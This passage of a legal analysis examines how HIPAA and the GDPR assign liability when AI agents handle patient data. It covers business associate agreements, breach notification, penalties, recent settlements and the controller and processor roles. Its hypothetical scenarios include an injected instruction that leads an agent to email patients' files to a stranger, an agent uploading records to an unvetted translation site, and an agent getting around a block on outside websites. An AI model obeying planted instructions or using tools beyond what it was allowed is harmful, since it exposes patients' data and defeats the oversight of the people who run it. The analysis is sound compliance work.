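4. failing to notify its customer of a breach,
5. using or disclosing PHI impermissibly,
6. failing to supply an electronic copy of a record where the BAA gives it that job,
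7. failing to make reasonable efforts to keep to the minimum necessary PHI,
8. failing, in certain circumstances, to account for disclosures,
9. failing to sign BAAs with its subcontractors,
10. failing to act on a subcontractor's material breach.

Only the covered entity is liable to HHS for violations outside the list. For instance, if the vendor's agent overcharges patients for copies of their records, HHS can pursue only the clinic, because Congress did not extend the fee limit to business associates.

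### What AI companies' BAAs leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of what their business associate agreements (BAAs) cover, and many of the features left off those lists let an agent connect to outside systems.

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists as eligible chat, agents that staff build and share within a workspace, the coding agent Codex, and most of the programming interface (API) that vendors use to call OpenAI's models. For tasks that run in OpenAI's cloud, it excludes browser use and network access. It also excludes agents shared with their own connections to other services, an "improved memory" that draws on past chats, and scheduled tasks triggered by activity in a connected app. Administrators can turn these features on, but users must keep PHI out of them.

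The clinic wants an agent that starts work when a patient's email arrives, but OpenAI's BAA would not cover that agent if the clinic built it with ChatGPT's triggered tasks. A vendor could do the same job under the BAA by writing its own software to watch the mailbox and call OpenAI's API, provided it had the right retention settings.

Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* divides the company's features into three classes: covered, available but not covered, and disabled. The Gmail and Google Calendar connectors, which a scheduling agent might well need, are available but not covered. Anthropic does not cover data that customers send to third parties through connectors or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools. It tells customers to keep PHI out of connectors when an agent runs on a user's own computer. Customers using its API under HIPAA can't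 use Anthropic's own tools for fetching web pages or running code, but they can let the model operate a computer screen.

A business associate agreement (BAA) can cover an agent even if the customer has contained it poorly. Anthropic's BAA, for example, covers its coding agent in "bypass permissions" mode, which lets the agent act with fewer approvals from the user. Anthropic lets the customer decide whether to allow that mode.

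OpenAI's standard terms also leave a lot to the customer. Under a healthcare addendum (OpenAI, 2024), the customer agrees that all the PHI it sends is the minimum necessary, which is hard to promise when an agent decides mid-task what to look up. The customer also agrees that only trained and qualified people, with any licence the work requires, will use the service for billing or claims. It is unclear how an agent that appeals claims unattended would meet that condition. The addendum covered the API only if OpenAI retained no data, but by November 2026 the company's list allowed PHI through certain API endpoints even where it retains data.

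These exclusions give AI companies only limited protection. A company's status as a business associate depends on what it does with PHI, so one that receives PHI through an excluded feature may still be a business associate for that data. However, the exclusion makes it easier for the company to argue that it neither knew nor should have known that it had received PHI. A clinic that sends PHI through an excluded feature is disclosing it without a BAA.

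### When the clinic answers for its vendor

HIPAA's agency rule, section 160.402(c), makes a covered entity liable for a civil money penalty when its agent, "including a workforce member or business associate", violates the rules while acting within the scope of the agency (FindLaw, *§ 45.160.402 Basis for a civil money penalty*). A business associate is liable for its subcontractors on the same terms. "Agent" has its common-law meaning here, so the clinic's agent would be the vendor, not the vendor's software.

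Until 2013, a clinic was not liable for a business associate's violations if it had a proper BAA and did not know of a pattern of violations. HHS has since removed that exception. In an undated FAQ, HHS still states that a covered entity is not "responsible or liable for the actions of its business associates", which no longer matches the regulation.

HHS decides whether a business associate is the clinic's agent mainly by whether the clinic has the right to control how the work is done, in particular by giving interim instructions after the relationship begins. If the clinic can exercise control only by amending the contract or suing for breach, the vendor is generally not its agent. A right of control counts even if the clinic never uses it, and whatever the contract calls the vendor. The clinic's expertise also matters. For example, a company hired to de-identify a small practice's records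 is probably not the practice's agent, because the practice would not know what instructions to give.

This test is hard to apply to an AI vendor. The clinic gives instructions ("appeal this refusal", "move her to Thursday") and the vendor's service is to carry them out, which suggests that the vendor is the clinic's agent. But the clinic can't tell the vendor how to store logs or which model to use, and it knows as little about language models as the small practice does about de-identification. HHS accepts that a business associate can be an agent for some activities and not others. It would be sensible to treat the vendor as the clinic's agent when it handles particular claims and messages, but not when it runs its servers. There seems to be no ruling on an AI vendor yet.

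If the vendor is the clinic's agent, HHS treats disobeyed instructions much as the employment cases do. In HHS's own example, which is very close to failure B, a business associate sends a health plan more than the minimum necessary information to get a bill paid, against the covered entity's clear instructions. HHS would probably treat this as within the scope of the agency. Conduct solely for the benefit of the business associate or a third party is generally outside that scope, so the clinic would have a decent defence under this section if the vendor copied the charts to build its own product.

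### A tool whose operator has no BAA

Suppose a patient's old records arrive as a scanned letter in Portuguese. The agent needs an English version for the insurer, so it finds a free translation website and uploads the letter. Nobody at the clinic or the vendor chose the site, and its operator has never heard of either.

The upload is a disclosure of protected health information (PHI). The clinic may hire a translator to help it get paid, but it must first sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with the translator. A vendor that hires a translator for the clinic must do the same. If the vendor hosts the AI agent, it has probably committed two of the ten failures by disclosing PHI impermissibly and using a subcontractor without a BAA. The clinic may be liable under section 160.402(c) if the vendor is its agent in the legal sense, and directly liable if the clinic runs the software itself.

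It is harder to say whether the website is a subcontractor, meaning someone to whom a business associate "delegates" a function. Its operator can object that nobody delegated anything to it, because a program merely filled in a public form. But the site received PHI and did part of the vendor's job, and if the agent's acts count as the vendor's, then the vendor chose the site as its translator.

HHS's guidance on cloud hosts is the nearest authority, and it supports treating the website as a business associate. Under the guidance, a host is a business associate even if it doesn't know that a customer is storing PHI with it. However, it escapes a penalty if it corrects the violation within 30 days of when it knew or should have known of it, unless its ignorance was due to its own wilful neglect. It stops being a business associate once it has securely returned the data, or destroyed them with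 the customer's agreement. On that approach, HIPAA would bind the translation site from the moment of the upload, but the site would rarely be penalised, and nearly all the practical liability would stay with the clinic and the vendor.

An agent could technically accept some business associate agreements (BAAs) itself, since Anthropic's is click-to-accept. But OpenAI requires an administrator with authority to accept its BAA on the organisation's behalf, and a clinic that let software accept such terms could hardly claim to have assessed the other company's safeguards. Under the BAA system, somebody is supposed to choose the recipients before any data move. An agent that picks its tools as it works skips that step, and the vendor can restore it only by restricting the agent to tools whose operators have already signed a BAA.

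The patient is worse off when the recipient does no work for the clinic. A stranger who obtains her chart by injecting an instruction into the agent is not a business associate under any reading of HIPAA, and HIPAA's privacy and security rules place no duties on him.

### Records that patients share themselves

If a patient downloads her own chart and pastes it into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA usually does not apply to the chatbot company. The company receives the chart from her and for her, so it is not acting on behalf of a covered entity. This follows from HHS's 2013 decision on personal health records, which are online services where patients keep their own medical information. HHS decided that a vendor offering such a record directly to patients is not a business associate. That remains true if a clinic's system sends data to the vendor with the patient's written authorisation, even if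 the clinic and the vendor have a technical agreement about how to exchange the data.

The company becomes a business associate if the clinic hires it to offer the service to the clinic's patients. If the company also offers the service directly to patients, it is a business associate only for the records it handles on the clinic's behalf. The same chatbot might therefore hold two copies of a patient's chart, one covered by HIPAA because she used the clinic's portal and one not covered because she used the company's own app on her phone.

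If a receptionist pastes a patient's chart into a personal chatbot account, the clinic would have a HIPAA violation, because the receptionist is acting for the clinic and the clinic has no business associate agreement (BAA) for that account. Anthropic does not let customers enable HIPAA on its Free, Pro, Max, Ultra or Team plans. A patient who pasted in the same chart at home would have to rely on consumer protection law and the company's privacy promises.

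## Breach, safeguards and penalties under HIPAA

If an AI agent causes a breach, HIPAA requires the clinic and its vendor to notify people, even if nobody was careless. They must also assess and reduce the risks to their electronic records in advance, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can penalise them for neglecting this even if nothing leaks.

### Use, disclosure and the minimum necessary

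The HIPAA Privacy Rule forbids every use or disclosure of protected health information (PHI) that it does not permit or require. Use means handling PHI within the organisation that holds it, including examining or analysing it, while disclosure means making it available outside that organisation. When a clinic's AI agent reads a chart to prepare a claim, the clinic is using PHI, and when the agent submits the claim, the clinic is disclosing it. Neither requires the patient's authorisation, because the rule permits use and disclosure for payment.

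The minimum necessary standard, in 45 CFR 164.502(b), requires the clinic to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request no more PHI than that purpose requires. The standard applies to billing, but not to disclosures to another provider for treatment or to the patient herself. The clinic must identify in advance which staff need which kinds of information, and adopt standard protocols for routine disclosures. It may not send a whole medical record unless it can specifically justify sending all of it. An agent whose login opens every chart fits badly with these requirements, because they depend on the clinic having already decided what each role needs to see.

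HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. They take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Organisations then have a further 180 days to comply, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). The 2021 proposal behind the amendments included an exception to the minimum necessary standard for coordinating patients' care. Such an exception would not excuse failure B, which happens in the process of getting a claim paid.

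### When a leak is a breach

Section 164.402 defines a breach as an acquisition, access, use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule does not permit and that compromises the security or privacy of the PHI. HIPAA presumes that any such event is a breach. The organisation can rebut the presumption by demonstrating a low probability that somebody has compromised the PHI, using a risk assessment that covers at least four factors:

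1. what the PHI contains, including how easily it identifies someone,
2. who used or received it,
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it,
4. how far the organisation has reduced the risk, for example by getting a reliable promise that the recipient destroyed it.

The definition of a breach has three exceptions: unintentional good-faith access by someone acting under the organisation's authority, inadvertent disclosure between authorised people in the same organisation, and disclosure to someone who could not reasonably have kept the information. The first two apply only if no further improper use or disclosure follows.

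The duty to notify also covers only "unsecured" PHI, which excludes PHI encrypted to a standard HHS accepts. This exclusion seldom applies when an agent leaks PHI, because the agent needs readable text and usually sends it in that form.

If the presumption stands, the clinic must notify each affected patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovering the breach. A business associate has the same limit for notifying the clinic, as HHS (2026) stressed when it announced a settlement with the software company MMG Fusion. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the clinic must also notify HHS when it notifies the patients. For smaller breaches, it has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to notify HHS. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the clinic must also tell the news media there.

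HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. An entry in the AI agent's log does not by itself count as the organisation's knowledge, because software is not a person. But if a clinic never checks the log, its 60 days to notify patients may start when a diligent clinic would have checked. If the vendor is legally the clinic's agent, the vendor's discovery counts as the clinic's. Otherwise, the clinic's 60 days generally start when the vendor tells it about the breach, so a patient could wait as long as 120 days after the vendor's discovery.

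### Failures A, B and C

In failure A, an injected instruction causes the agent to email forty patients' files to a stranger. HIPAA does not permit this disclosure, and none of the four factors helps the clinic. The files identify patients and describe their illnesses. The recipient set out to get the files and now has them, and the clinic could not rely on any promise from him to delete them. The clinic must notify all forty patients within 60 days. If it discovered the leak in December 2026, it would have until 1 March 2027 to notify HHS. If the agent had sent all 4,000 patients' files, the clinic would also have to notify HHS, and almost certainly the media, within the same 60 days.

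In failure B, the insurer asked for proof of one visit and received the whole chart. The Privacy Rule permitted the clinic to disclose the visit but probably not the rest. HHS explained in 2013 that disclosing more than the minimum necessary can be a breach and calls for the same risk assessment. The clinic has a good chance of rebutting the presumption of breach, because the insurer has its own HIPAA duties and can confirm that it deleted the extra pages. If the clinic succeeds, nobody owes the patient a notice, but the clinic must keep the assessment because it has the burden of proof. Its argument is weaker if the extra pages mention an addiction and the insurer's staff have already read them. If the agent had sent the chart to the patient's employer instead, the clinic would almost certainly have to notify her.

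"Silent" access, where an agent retrieves identifiers it does not need but does not reveal them, can be an impermissible use. The good-faith exception would not cover the agent, because it protects only workforce members and other persons. The clinic would therefore need a risk assessment showing a low probability that the identifiers were compromised. It should be able to show this if they reached only companies that had signed a business associate agreement (BAA).

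In Failure C, a letter about one patient includes another patient's debts. Debts for care are PHI, so the clinic must notify the patient whose debts leaked. The recipient is a private individual with no HIPAA duties who has probably read the letter, so the presumption of a breach is hard to rebut unless the letter comes back unopened. If the data came from another clinic through pooled memory, the vendor must notify that clinic, which must then notify its patient, who may never have heard of the clinic that sent the letter.

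*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example that resembles failure C but does not involve memory. A vendor has trained a hospital's note-writing model on old discharge summaries that still contained names. The model suggests an ending for patient A's note that includes patient B's name and appointment, and a doctor accepts it. While the note stays among authorised staff, the hospital might rely on one of the exceptions. The hospital loses that protection when patient A downloads her record and reads about patient B.

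Removing names before training would reduce this risk but might not take the data outside HIPAA. The most common way to de-identify data under HIPAA is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, but this works only if the organisation has no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that evidence of a model reproducing patient information could call this condition into question. How the condition applies to leaks from models is still uncertain.

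### What the Security Rule requires

The Security Rule requires organisations to protect electronic PHI against threats and improper disclosures that they can reasonably anticipate. Injected instructions are surely such a threat by now. The rule also lets an organisation consider its size, its costs and the likelihood of harm when choosing safeguards, so a small clinic does not need the same safeguards as a hospital chain.

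An organisation must first carry out an "accurate and thorough" risk analysis. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) explains that this already means listing the organisation's technology, tracing how PHI moves through it and identifying everywhere PHI may end up. For the clinic's agent, those places include the prompts, the model developer's servers, the long-term memory, the logs and every tool. The clinic can complete that list if the vendor fixes the set of tools in advance, but not if the agent can find new tools on the web. In that case, the clinic would have to record the gap as a risk and reduce it to a reasonable level. This is probably the best argument that HIPAA already requires containment, although the rule never mentions agents.

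The access control standard limits access and requires a unique name or number for tracking each user. An agent that works under a receptionist's login undermines this tracking, because the record system's log cannot show whether the agent or the receptionist opened a chart.

The audit controls standard, section 164.312(b), requires the organisation to have ways to "record and examine" activity in systems that hold PHI, so storing logs that nobody reads is not enough. An agent might look up thousands of records in a day, far more than an office manager could check, so the clinic would need software to find unusual lookups. It would also need to check completed tasks as well as failed ones, since most of the leaks that Staab and colleagues observed happened on tasks the agent otherwise completed.

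### The proposed rewrite is not final

HHS published a proposal to rewrite the Security Rule on 6 January 2025. Some safeguards, including encryption, are currently "addressable", which means that an organisation must adopt them if they are reasonable and appropriate. If they are not, it must document why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. The rewrite would make nearly all safeguards compulsory. HHS lists further proposals that would affect agents:

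- an inventory of technology and a map of how PHI moves, which the organisation would update at least once a year and after relevant changes,
- multi-factor authentication and encryption, with limited exceptions,
- network segmentation, which divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest,
- yearly written proof from each business associate that an expert has checked its technical safeguards.

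The last of these would help a small clinic, which now has little way of knowing whether its vendor's safeguards exist. The proposal also asks for comments on AI.

HHS has not finalized this rewrite. It received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS moved the rewrite to "long-term actions" in its 2026 agenda and projected a final rule for July 2027. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones (*HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026). In November the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of health record software, was still asking HHS to revise the text (*HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"*,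 2026).

The existing Security Rule therefore still applies. The rewrite is separate from the Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026, which are final but mostly concern patients' access to their records and the sharing of information for their care.

### Is an agent's email a disclosure?

The most important court decision limiting HHS's penalties is *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) decided in January 2021. In 2012 and 2013, the hospital had an unencrypted laptop stolen and lost two unencrypted USB drives. Together, the devices held the records of more than 33,000 people. HHS imposed a penalty of $4,348,000.

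The court vacated the penalty for four reasons. The Security Rule required "a mechanism" for encryption, and the hospital had one, even though nobody had applied it to these devices. HHS had not penalised other organisations for similar losses and could not justify the difference. HHS had also misread the annual limits on penalties, and it conceded in court that it could not defend a penalty above $450,000.

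The fourth reason was that losing a device is not a disclosure. The court read the verbs in HIPAA's definition of disclosure, such as releasing and transferring, as describing an affirmative act. It also held that somebody outside the organisation must receive the information, and HHS had not shown that anyone did.

An agent's email fits that definition much better than a stolen laptop does, because the clinic's own system sends the file to an outside address and keeps a copy in the sent folder. The court was distinguishing acts from losses and had no reason to distinguish human acts from automated ones. The clinic could still object that an act needs an actor and that no person chose to send this email. But if billing software mails a statement to the wrong address, the clinic has disclosed it even if no employee saw it. Otherwise a clinic could avoid much of the Privacy Rule by automating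 its mail.

Failure A is harder, but the email is probably still a disclosure, because the agent hands over the files like the tricked receptionist, whereas a burglar who copies files from a server gets no help from inside. The clinic can still say that a thief took the files and merely used the agent to do it, and a court in the Fifth Circuit could agree.

HHS still interprets disclosure broadly. In July 2026 it alleged that OSF Healthcare, an Illinois-based hospital system, had impermissibly disclosed the PHI of 53,907 people when attackers stole it. OSF settled, so no court reviewed the allegation.

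*M.D. Anderson* does not release a clinic from its duty to notify patients, because the definition of a breach also includes acquisition and access. The decision may help a clinic more under the Security Rule. If a safeguard only has to exist, a clinic with a working filter on outgoing email could argue that one missed message is not a violation. The clinic would still need an accurate risk analysis.

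### The settlements

Most HIPAA cases that end in a payment are settlements, in which the organisation also agrees to a corrective plan under HHS monitoring. HHS announced these nine between August 2025 and July 2026:

| Organisation | Role | Announced | People affected | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BST & Co. CPAs | Business associate | August 2025 | Not given | $175,000 | – |
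| Top of the World Ranch | Provider | February 2026 | 1,980 | $103,000 | $52 |
| MMG Fusion | Business associate | March 2026 | About 15 million | $10,000 | Under $0.001 |
| Assured Imaging | Provider | April 2026 | 244,813 | $375,000 | $1.53 |
| Consociate Health | Business associate | April 2026 | 136,539 | $225,000 | $1.65 |
| Regional Women's Health Group | Provider | April 2026 | 37,989 | $320,000 | $8.42 |
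| Star Group health plan | Health plan | April 2026 | 9,316 | $245,000 | $26.30 |
| Spencer Gifts health plans | Health plan | June 2026 | 10,023 | $450,000 | $44.90 |
| OSF Healthcare | Provider | July 2026 | 53,907 | $552,250 | $10.24 |

None of the nine cases concerned an AI tool, let alone an agent. In each one an outsider got into the organisation's systems, and HHS faulted the organisation's risk analysis. These cases differ from one in which an agent sends too much information to an insurer without any attacker being involved.

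MMG Fusion had the largest breach but made the smallest payment. HHS took the company's financial condition into account, and MMG also accepted three years of monitoring. MMG had not notified its customers of the December 2020 attack, and HHS learned of it from a complaint. The company admitted no wrongdoing, according to Saul Ewing's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach*.

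HHS announced the four April settlements together, for a total of $1,165,000. In the June case, HHS also faulted the Spencer Gifts plans for lacking reasonable privacy and security policies. The case most like the clinic's involved Top of the World Ranch, an addiction treatment centre. A phishing email gave an outsider access to one employee's mailbox, and HHS (2026) announced the settlement almost three years after the centre reported the breach.

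Other cases took longer. The accounting firm BST discovered ransomware on its systems in December 2019, and HHS (2025) announced the settlement more than five and a half years later. At that pace, a leak by an agent in late 2026 might not lead to a settlement until after 2030, so the lack of agent cases among these nine is weak evidence about how HHS would treat one. HHS reorganised its enforcement staff in May 2026 and created a dedicated unit for HIPAA privacy and security, according to National Law Review's *HHS Restructuring and New Enforcement Signal Increased Focus on Privacy* (2026).

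### Penalty tiers

If a case does not settle, HHS can impose a civil penalty that depends on the organisation's state of mind. The approximate amounts, after adjustment for inflation, are:

| State of mind | Penalty per violation | Annual cap for identical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 to $73,000 | $36,500 |
| Reasonable cause: knew or should have known, without wilful neglect | $1,460 to $73,000 | $146,000 |
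| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,600 to $73,000 | $365,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,000 to $2.19 million | $2.19 million |

The regulation applies the highest cap to all four tiers. Since 2019, HHS has used its enforcement discretion to apply lower caps, after concluding that it had misread the statute.

The lowest tier is close to strict liability, since it applies even when an organisation could not have known of the violation. But the 30-day grace period for corrections covers clinics as well as cloud hosts, so a clinic that quickly finds a leak and cuts off the agent's access could pay nothing, unless it was guilty of wilful neglect. Wilful neglect means a conscious, intentional failure to comply or reckless indifference to the duty. Leaving the agent running unchanged after a first leak might well qualify.

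HHS can count each affected patient as a separate violation. For the forty files in failure A, the minimum penalty would be $5,800 in the lowest tier and $58,400 for reasonable cause. At the reasonable-cause minimum, the penalty reaches its annual cap at 100 patients, so a leak of all 4,000 files would bring the same penalty as a leak of 100 unless HHS found other violations.

The stranger who planted the instruction could be prosecuted. Knowingly obtaining identifiable health information from a covered entity without authorisation is a federal crime, and the maximum sentence is ten years if the offender intended to sell the information or use it for personal gain or malicious harm.

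### State attorneys general and patients

Since 2009, state attorneys general have been able to sue under HIPAA on behalf of their states' residents. The court can order the organisation to stop the violation and award damages of up to $100 per violation, capped at $25,000 a year for violations of the same requirement. A state can't sue while a federal action over the same violation is pending. Because these sums are small, attorneys general often add claims under their own states' consumer protection or data breach laws.

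Patients can complain to HHS but cannot sue under HIPAA. They also receive no share of the penalties. In 2009, Congress gave HHS three years to write a rule for sharing penalties and settlements with people who were harmed. HHS now plans to propose one in November 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The nearest earlier case about a healthcare AI tool was a state case that did not rely on HIPAA or involve a leak of patient data. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of serious fabrications, of less than 1 in 100,000. Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and that the company had violated the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied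 wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain its accuracy figures and tell customers about known risks.

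## Controller and processor: who decides under the GDPR when software chooses the steps

The GDPR covers almost anyone, in any industry, who processes personal data, which means any information about an identifiable living person. Processing includes collecting, reading, storing and sending data. A clinic in Ohio that treats only local patients is generally outside the GDPR, so suppose instead that the clinic, its vendor and the model developer are all in Spain. Each company's duties would then depend mainly on whether it decides why and how the agent uses patient data.

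### The three roles

Under Article 4(7), a controller is a person or body that "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing, meaning why and how it happens. A controller must have a legal ground for the processing, tell people about it, and respond when they ask to see or delete their data. The role depends on the facts more than on what a contract calls each party. A controller doesn't need access to the data, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 in a case about an organisation that ran a Facebook fan page.

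A processor is a separate person or body that processes personal data on the controller's behalf. The clinic's receptionist is not a processor, because she is part of the clinic. The AI agent can't be a processor or a controller, because it is neither a person nor a body.

Under Article 28, the clinic may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and its contract must limit them to its documented instructions. The vendor may not bring in the model developer as a further processor without the clinic's written authorisation. The clinic can give this authorisation in general terms, but the vendor must then tell the clinic about each change so that it can object. A US clinic, by contrast, may never learn which model developer its business associate uses.

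Processors also make choices, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, distinguished two kinds of means in guidelines it adopted in 2021. Only the controller may decide the essential means: which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who may have access. A processor may choose the non-essential means, which are practical matters such as the type of software or the detailed security measures. The vendor can therefore pick the database that holds the agent's memory, but the clinic must decide how long a diagnosis stays in it. The vendor may offer a standard service on standard terms, provided that the clinic receives a detailed description and approves it. A small clinic can't excuse unlawful terms by saying that the vendor had more bargaining power.

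Under Article 26, controllers that determine purposes and means together are joint controllers. According to the EDPB, they may take a common decision, or separate decisions that complement each other so closely that the processing would not be possible without both. Joint controllers must agree who performs which duties and make the essence of that agreement available, and a patient can exercise her rights against any of them. If the clinic and a hospital set up one agent to run a shared waiting list, they would be joint controllers of the list, but not necessarily of anything else. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

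### Whether anyone decided what the agent chose

An agent can choose several of the essential means. It chooses a recipient when it uploads a patient's letter to a translation website. In failure B it chooses which pages of the chart to send, and in failure D it may read data about people who have never been the clinic's patients. If nobody at the clinic or the vendor made those choices, one could argue that nobody determined the means and that the processing has no controller.

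The EDPB says that an employee who takes the employer's data for their own purposes can become a controller. Software can't be a controller, so when an agent goes beyond its task, either one of the companies or people behind it is the controller or there isn't one.

A Court of Justice decision from December 2023 makes it unlikely that nobody is the controller. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a Lithuanian public health centre asked a company to develop a mobile app, but never bought it and said it had not agreed to its release. The court held that the centre could still be a controller if it had taken part in determining the purposes and means, even without agreeing to specific processing operations. It would not be a controller if it had expressly objected before the app's release. A clinic that uses an agent to handle its claims has surely taken part to at least that extent. The comparison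 is imperfect because the Lithuanian app processed data as it was designed to, whereas the clinic may never have imagined the translation website.

AEPD deals with that difficulty by treating autonomy as a design decision of the controller. It describes four levels:

- the agent proposes and a human carries out the action,
- the agent and the human collaborate,
- the agent acts after consulting a human or getting approval,
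- the agent acts and a human observes.

A clinic that chooses the last level has decided to let software pick the steps. AEPD adds that a controller contributes to what an agent accesses, if only by choosing to use one. This is convincing when the clinic gave the agent open access to the web, because the clinic in effect decided that any website could receive patient data. It is less convincing when the clinic blocked outside websites and the agent found a way around the block. Even then, the clinic chose the agent and used it for the clinic's own purpose, so its better argument is that it took proper care.

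The AEPD traces an agent's behaviour to its developers, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets its goals. But contributing to a leak does not make someone a controller. A developer may have trained a model that tends to disclose too much personal data without deciding why or how a clinic uses its patients' data.

### An office assistant, a travel agency and an agent

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes AEPD as the first European data protection authority to publish such detailed guidance on agents. In AEPD's example, an agent finds a trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, checks exchange rates, transport and the weather, buys the tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. An office assistant or an outside travel agency could do the same work with the same data. AEPD concludes that the data protection analysis is the same in all three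 cases, and advises organisations to start by imagining people doing each of the agent's operations. The assistant is part of the organisation, while the travel agency is its processor. A vendor that runs the whole agent for a clinic is also a processor.

AEPD applies the same method to the outside services an agent uses:

| What the agent does | Example | Role of the outside service |
|---|---|---|
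| Fetches information that is not personal, without identifying the user | Opening hours | None |
| Sends information that is not personal, but the service links it to a user | A service that saves the context of the user's requests | Processor |
| Sends personal data for the service to work on | Translation | Processor |
| Fetches personal data that another organisation holds for its own purposes | A car rental firm's bill for an employee | Separate controller |
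| Reports treatment costs to an insurer | A clinic's claim | Separate controller |

Under the AEPD's general rule, the translation website's operator is a processor when the site receives the patient's letter. But the operator has not signed a contract with the clinic, and the clinic has not authorised anyone to use the site. If the site's terms allow the operator to keep uploaded text to improve its own product, the operator is also a controller for that use.

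Comparing an agent to a human assistant helps identify who has which role, but it can make the agent look simpler than it is. An agent that contacts a hotel may leave a transcript of its reasoning on a third company's servers, which a human assistant usually would not. The AEPD accepts that an agent's digital components may process additional data, partly through calls to outside tools. The controller must therefore document how data flow through the system, identify each third party and its role, and tell people about new recipients. These people include the staff who use the agent, because their data may also go to the model developer.

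As with HIPAA's risk analysis, this works only for services chosen in advance, which is a good reason to adopt the catalogue of approved services that AEPD recommends. AEPD also warns that an agent could give consent or enter a contract on a user's behalf, perhaps in exchange for access to a service. By clicking "accept", the agent might create a relationship with a controller the user has never heard of.

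### The UK and Dutch regulators

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, which defines controller and processor in essentially the same way. The ICO takes much the same view as AEPD in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents. It argues that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors. Developers and deployers may not fully control what an agent does, but they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate.

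The ICO gives more attention to suppliers. It doubts that members of the public can maintain the controls on an agent without help, so it says suppliers must govern their systems properly before selling them and make sure the systems suit their customers. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle which suppliers are controllers. The ICO's list of new risks from agents includes the difficulty of determining controller and processor responsibilities along the supply chain.

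The report has little legal weight. The ICO describes its contents as early thoughts, and *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*, from the law firm Covington's Inside Privacy, notes that the report states that it is not "guidance" or "formal regulatory expectations".

In October 2026 the ICO began collecting evidence for its guidance and for a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, with 30 requests for evidence (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). One asks what developers should tell deployers so that deployers can set out controller and processor roles, so the ICO evidently does not think that deployers can always work this out for themselves. But "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", said the ICO's Richard Nevinson (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

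The Dutch data protection authority warned on 12 February 2026 of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw, the software that Shapira and colleagues used in their laboratory. An attacker who takes over an agent with wide access to someone's apps may get into all of that person's accounts. The warning does not address who is the controller or processor, but it is relevant to that question because anyone can install OpenClaw. An employee who connects it to the clinic's mailbox to save time may make the clinic the controller of processing that its managers know nothing about.

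### When a processor becomes a controller

Under Article 28(10), the GDPR treats a processor as a controller if it breaks the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing. This applies only to the processing in question. The processor then needs its own legal ground, and it must inform the people whose data it processes and respond to their requests. To process health data, it also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, which otherwise forbids such processing.

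Suppose the vendor uses the logs of the clinic's agent to train its next product. The clinic's purpose was to book appointments and get claims paid, while improving a product for other customers is the vendor's own purpose. If the clinic hasn't given permission, Article 28(10) clearly makes the vendor a controller for that training. If the contract allows the training, the vendor is still a controller, because it is still pursuing its own purpose. The clinic would then be disclosing patient data to another controller and would need a legal ground for that. AEPD accepts that a service's reuse of data for retraining can be legitimate, but expects the controller to watch for it.

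Some reuse is harder to classify. A vendor that studies the clinic's logs to find out why the agent misaddressed a letter is still working for the clinic. If it uses the same logs to build a better address checker for all its customers, it is partly working for itself and would be wise to remove the personal data first.

According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), several technology companies had planned to train their models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. The Commission, Ireland's regulator, leads GDPR supervision of many large technology companies. It announced on 4 December that the companies had committed not to train on these messages. It considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. Becoming a controller therefore adds to a company's duties without giving it a right to use the data.

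In Failure C, one patient's debts turn up in another person's letter. Who the controller is depends on why the memory mixed their data. If the vendor meant to keep each clinic's data separate and a software fault mixed them, it remains a processor because it had no new purpose, though it has probably broken its contract and its security duties. If the vendor deliberately pooled the clinics' memories to improve its product for everyone, it chose a use that no clinic had instructed, and Article 28(10) should apply. If the mixing happened inside a single clinic's memory, that clinic is the controller of both patients' data. The AEPD would ask the clinic why the agent needs to remember past patients' personal data, and what legal ground the clinic has for using that data each time the agent runs.

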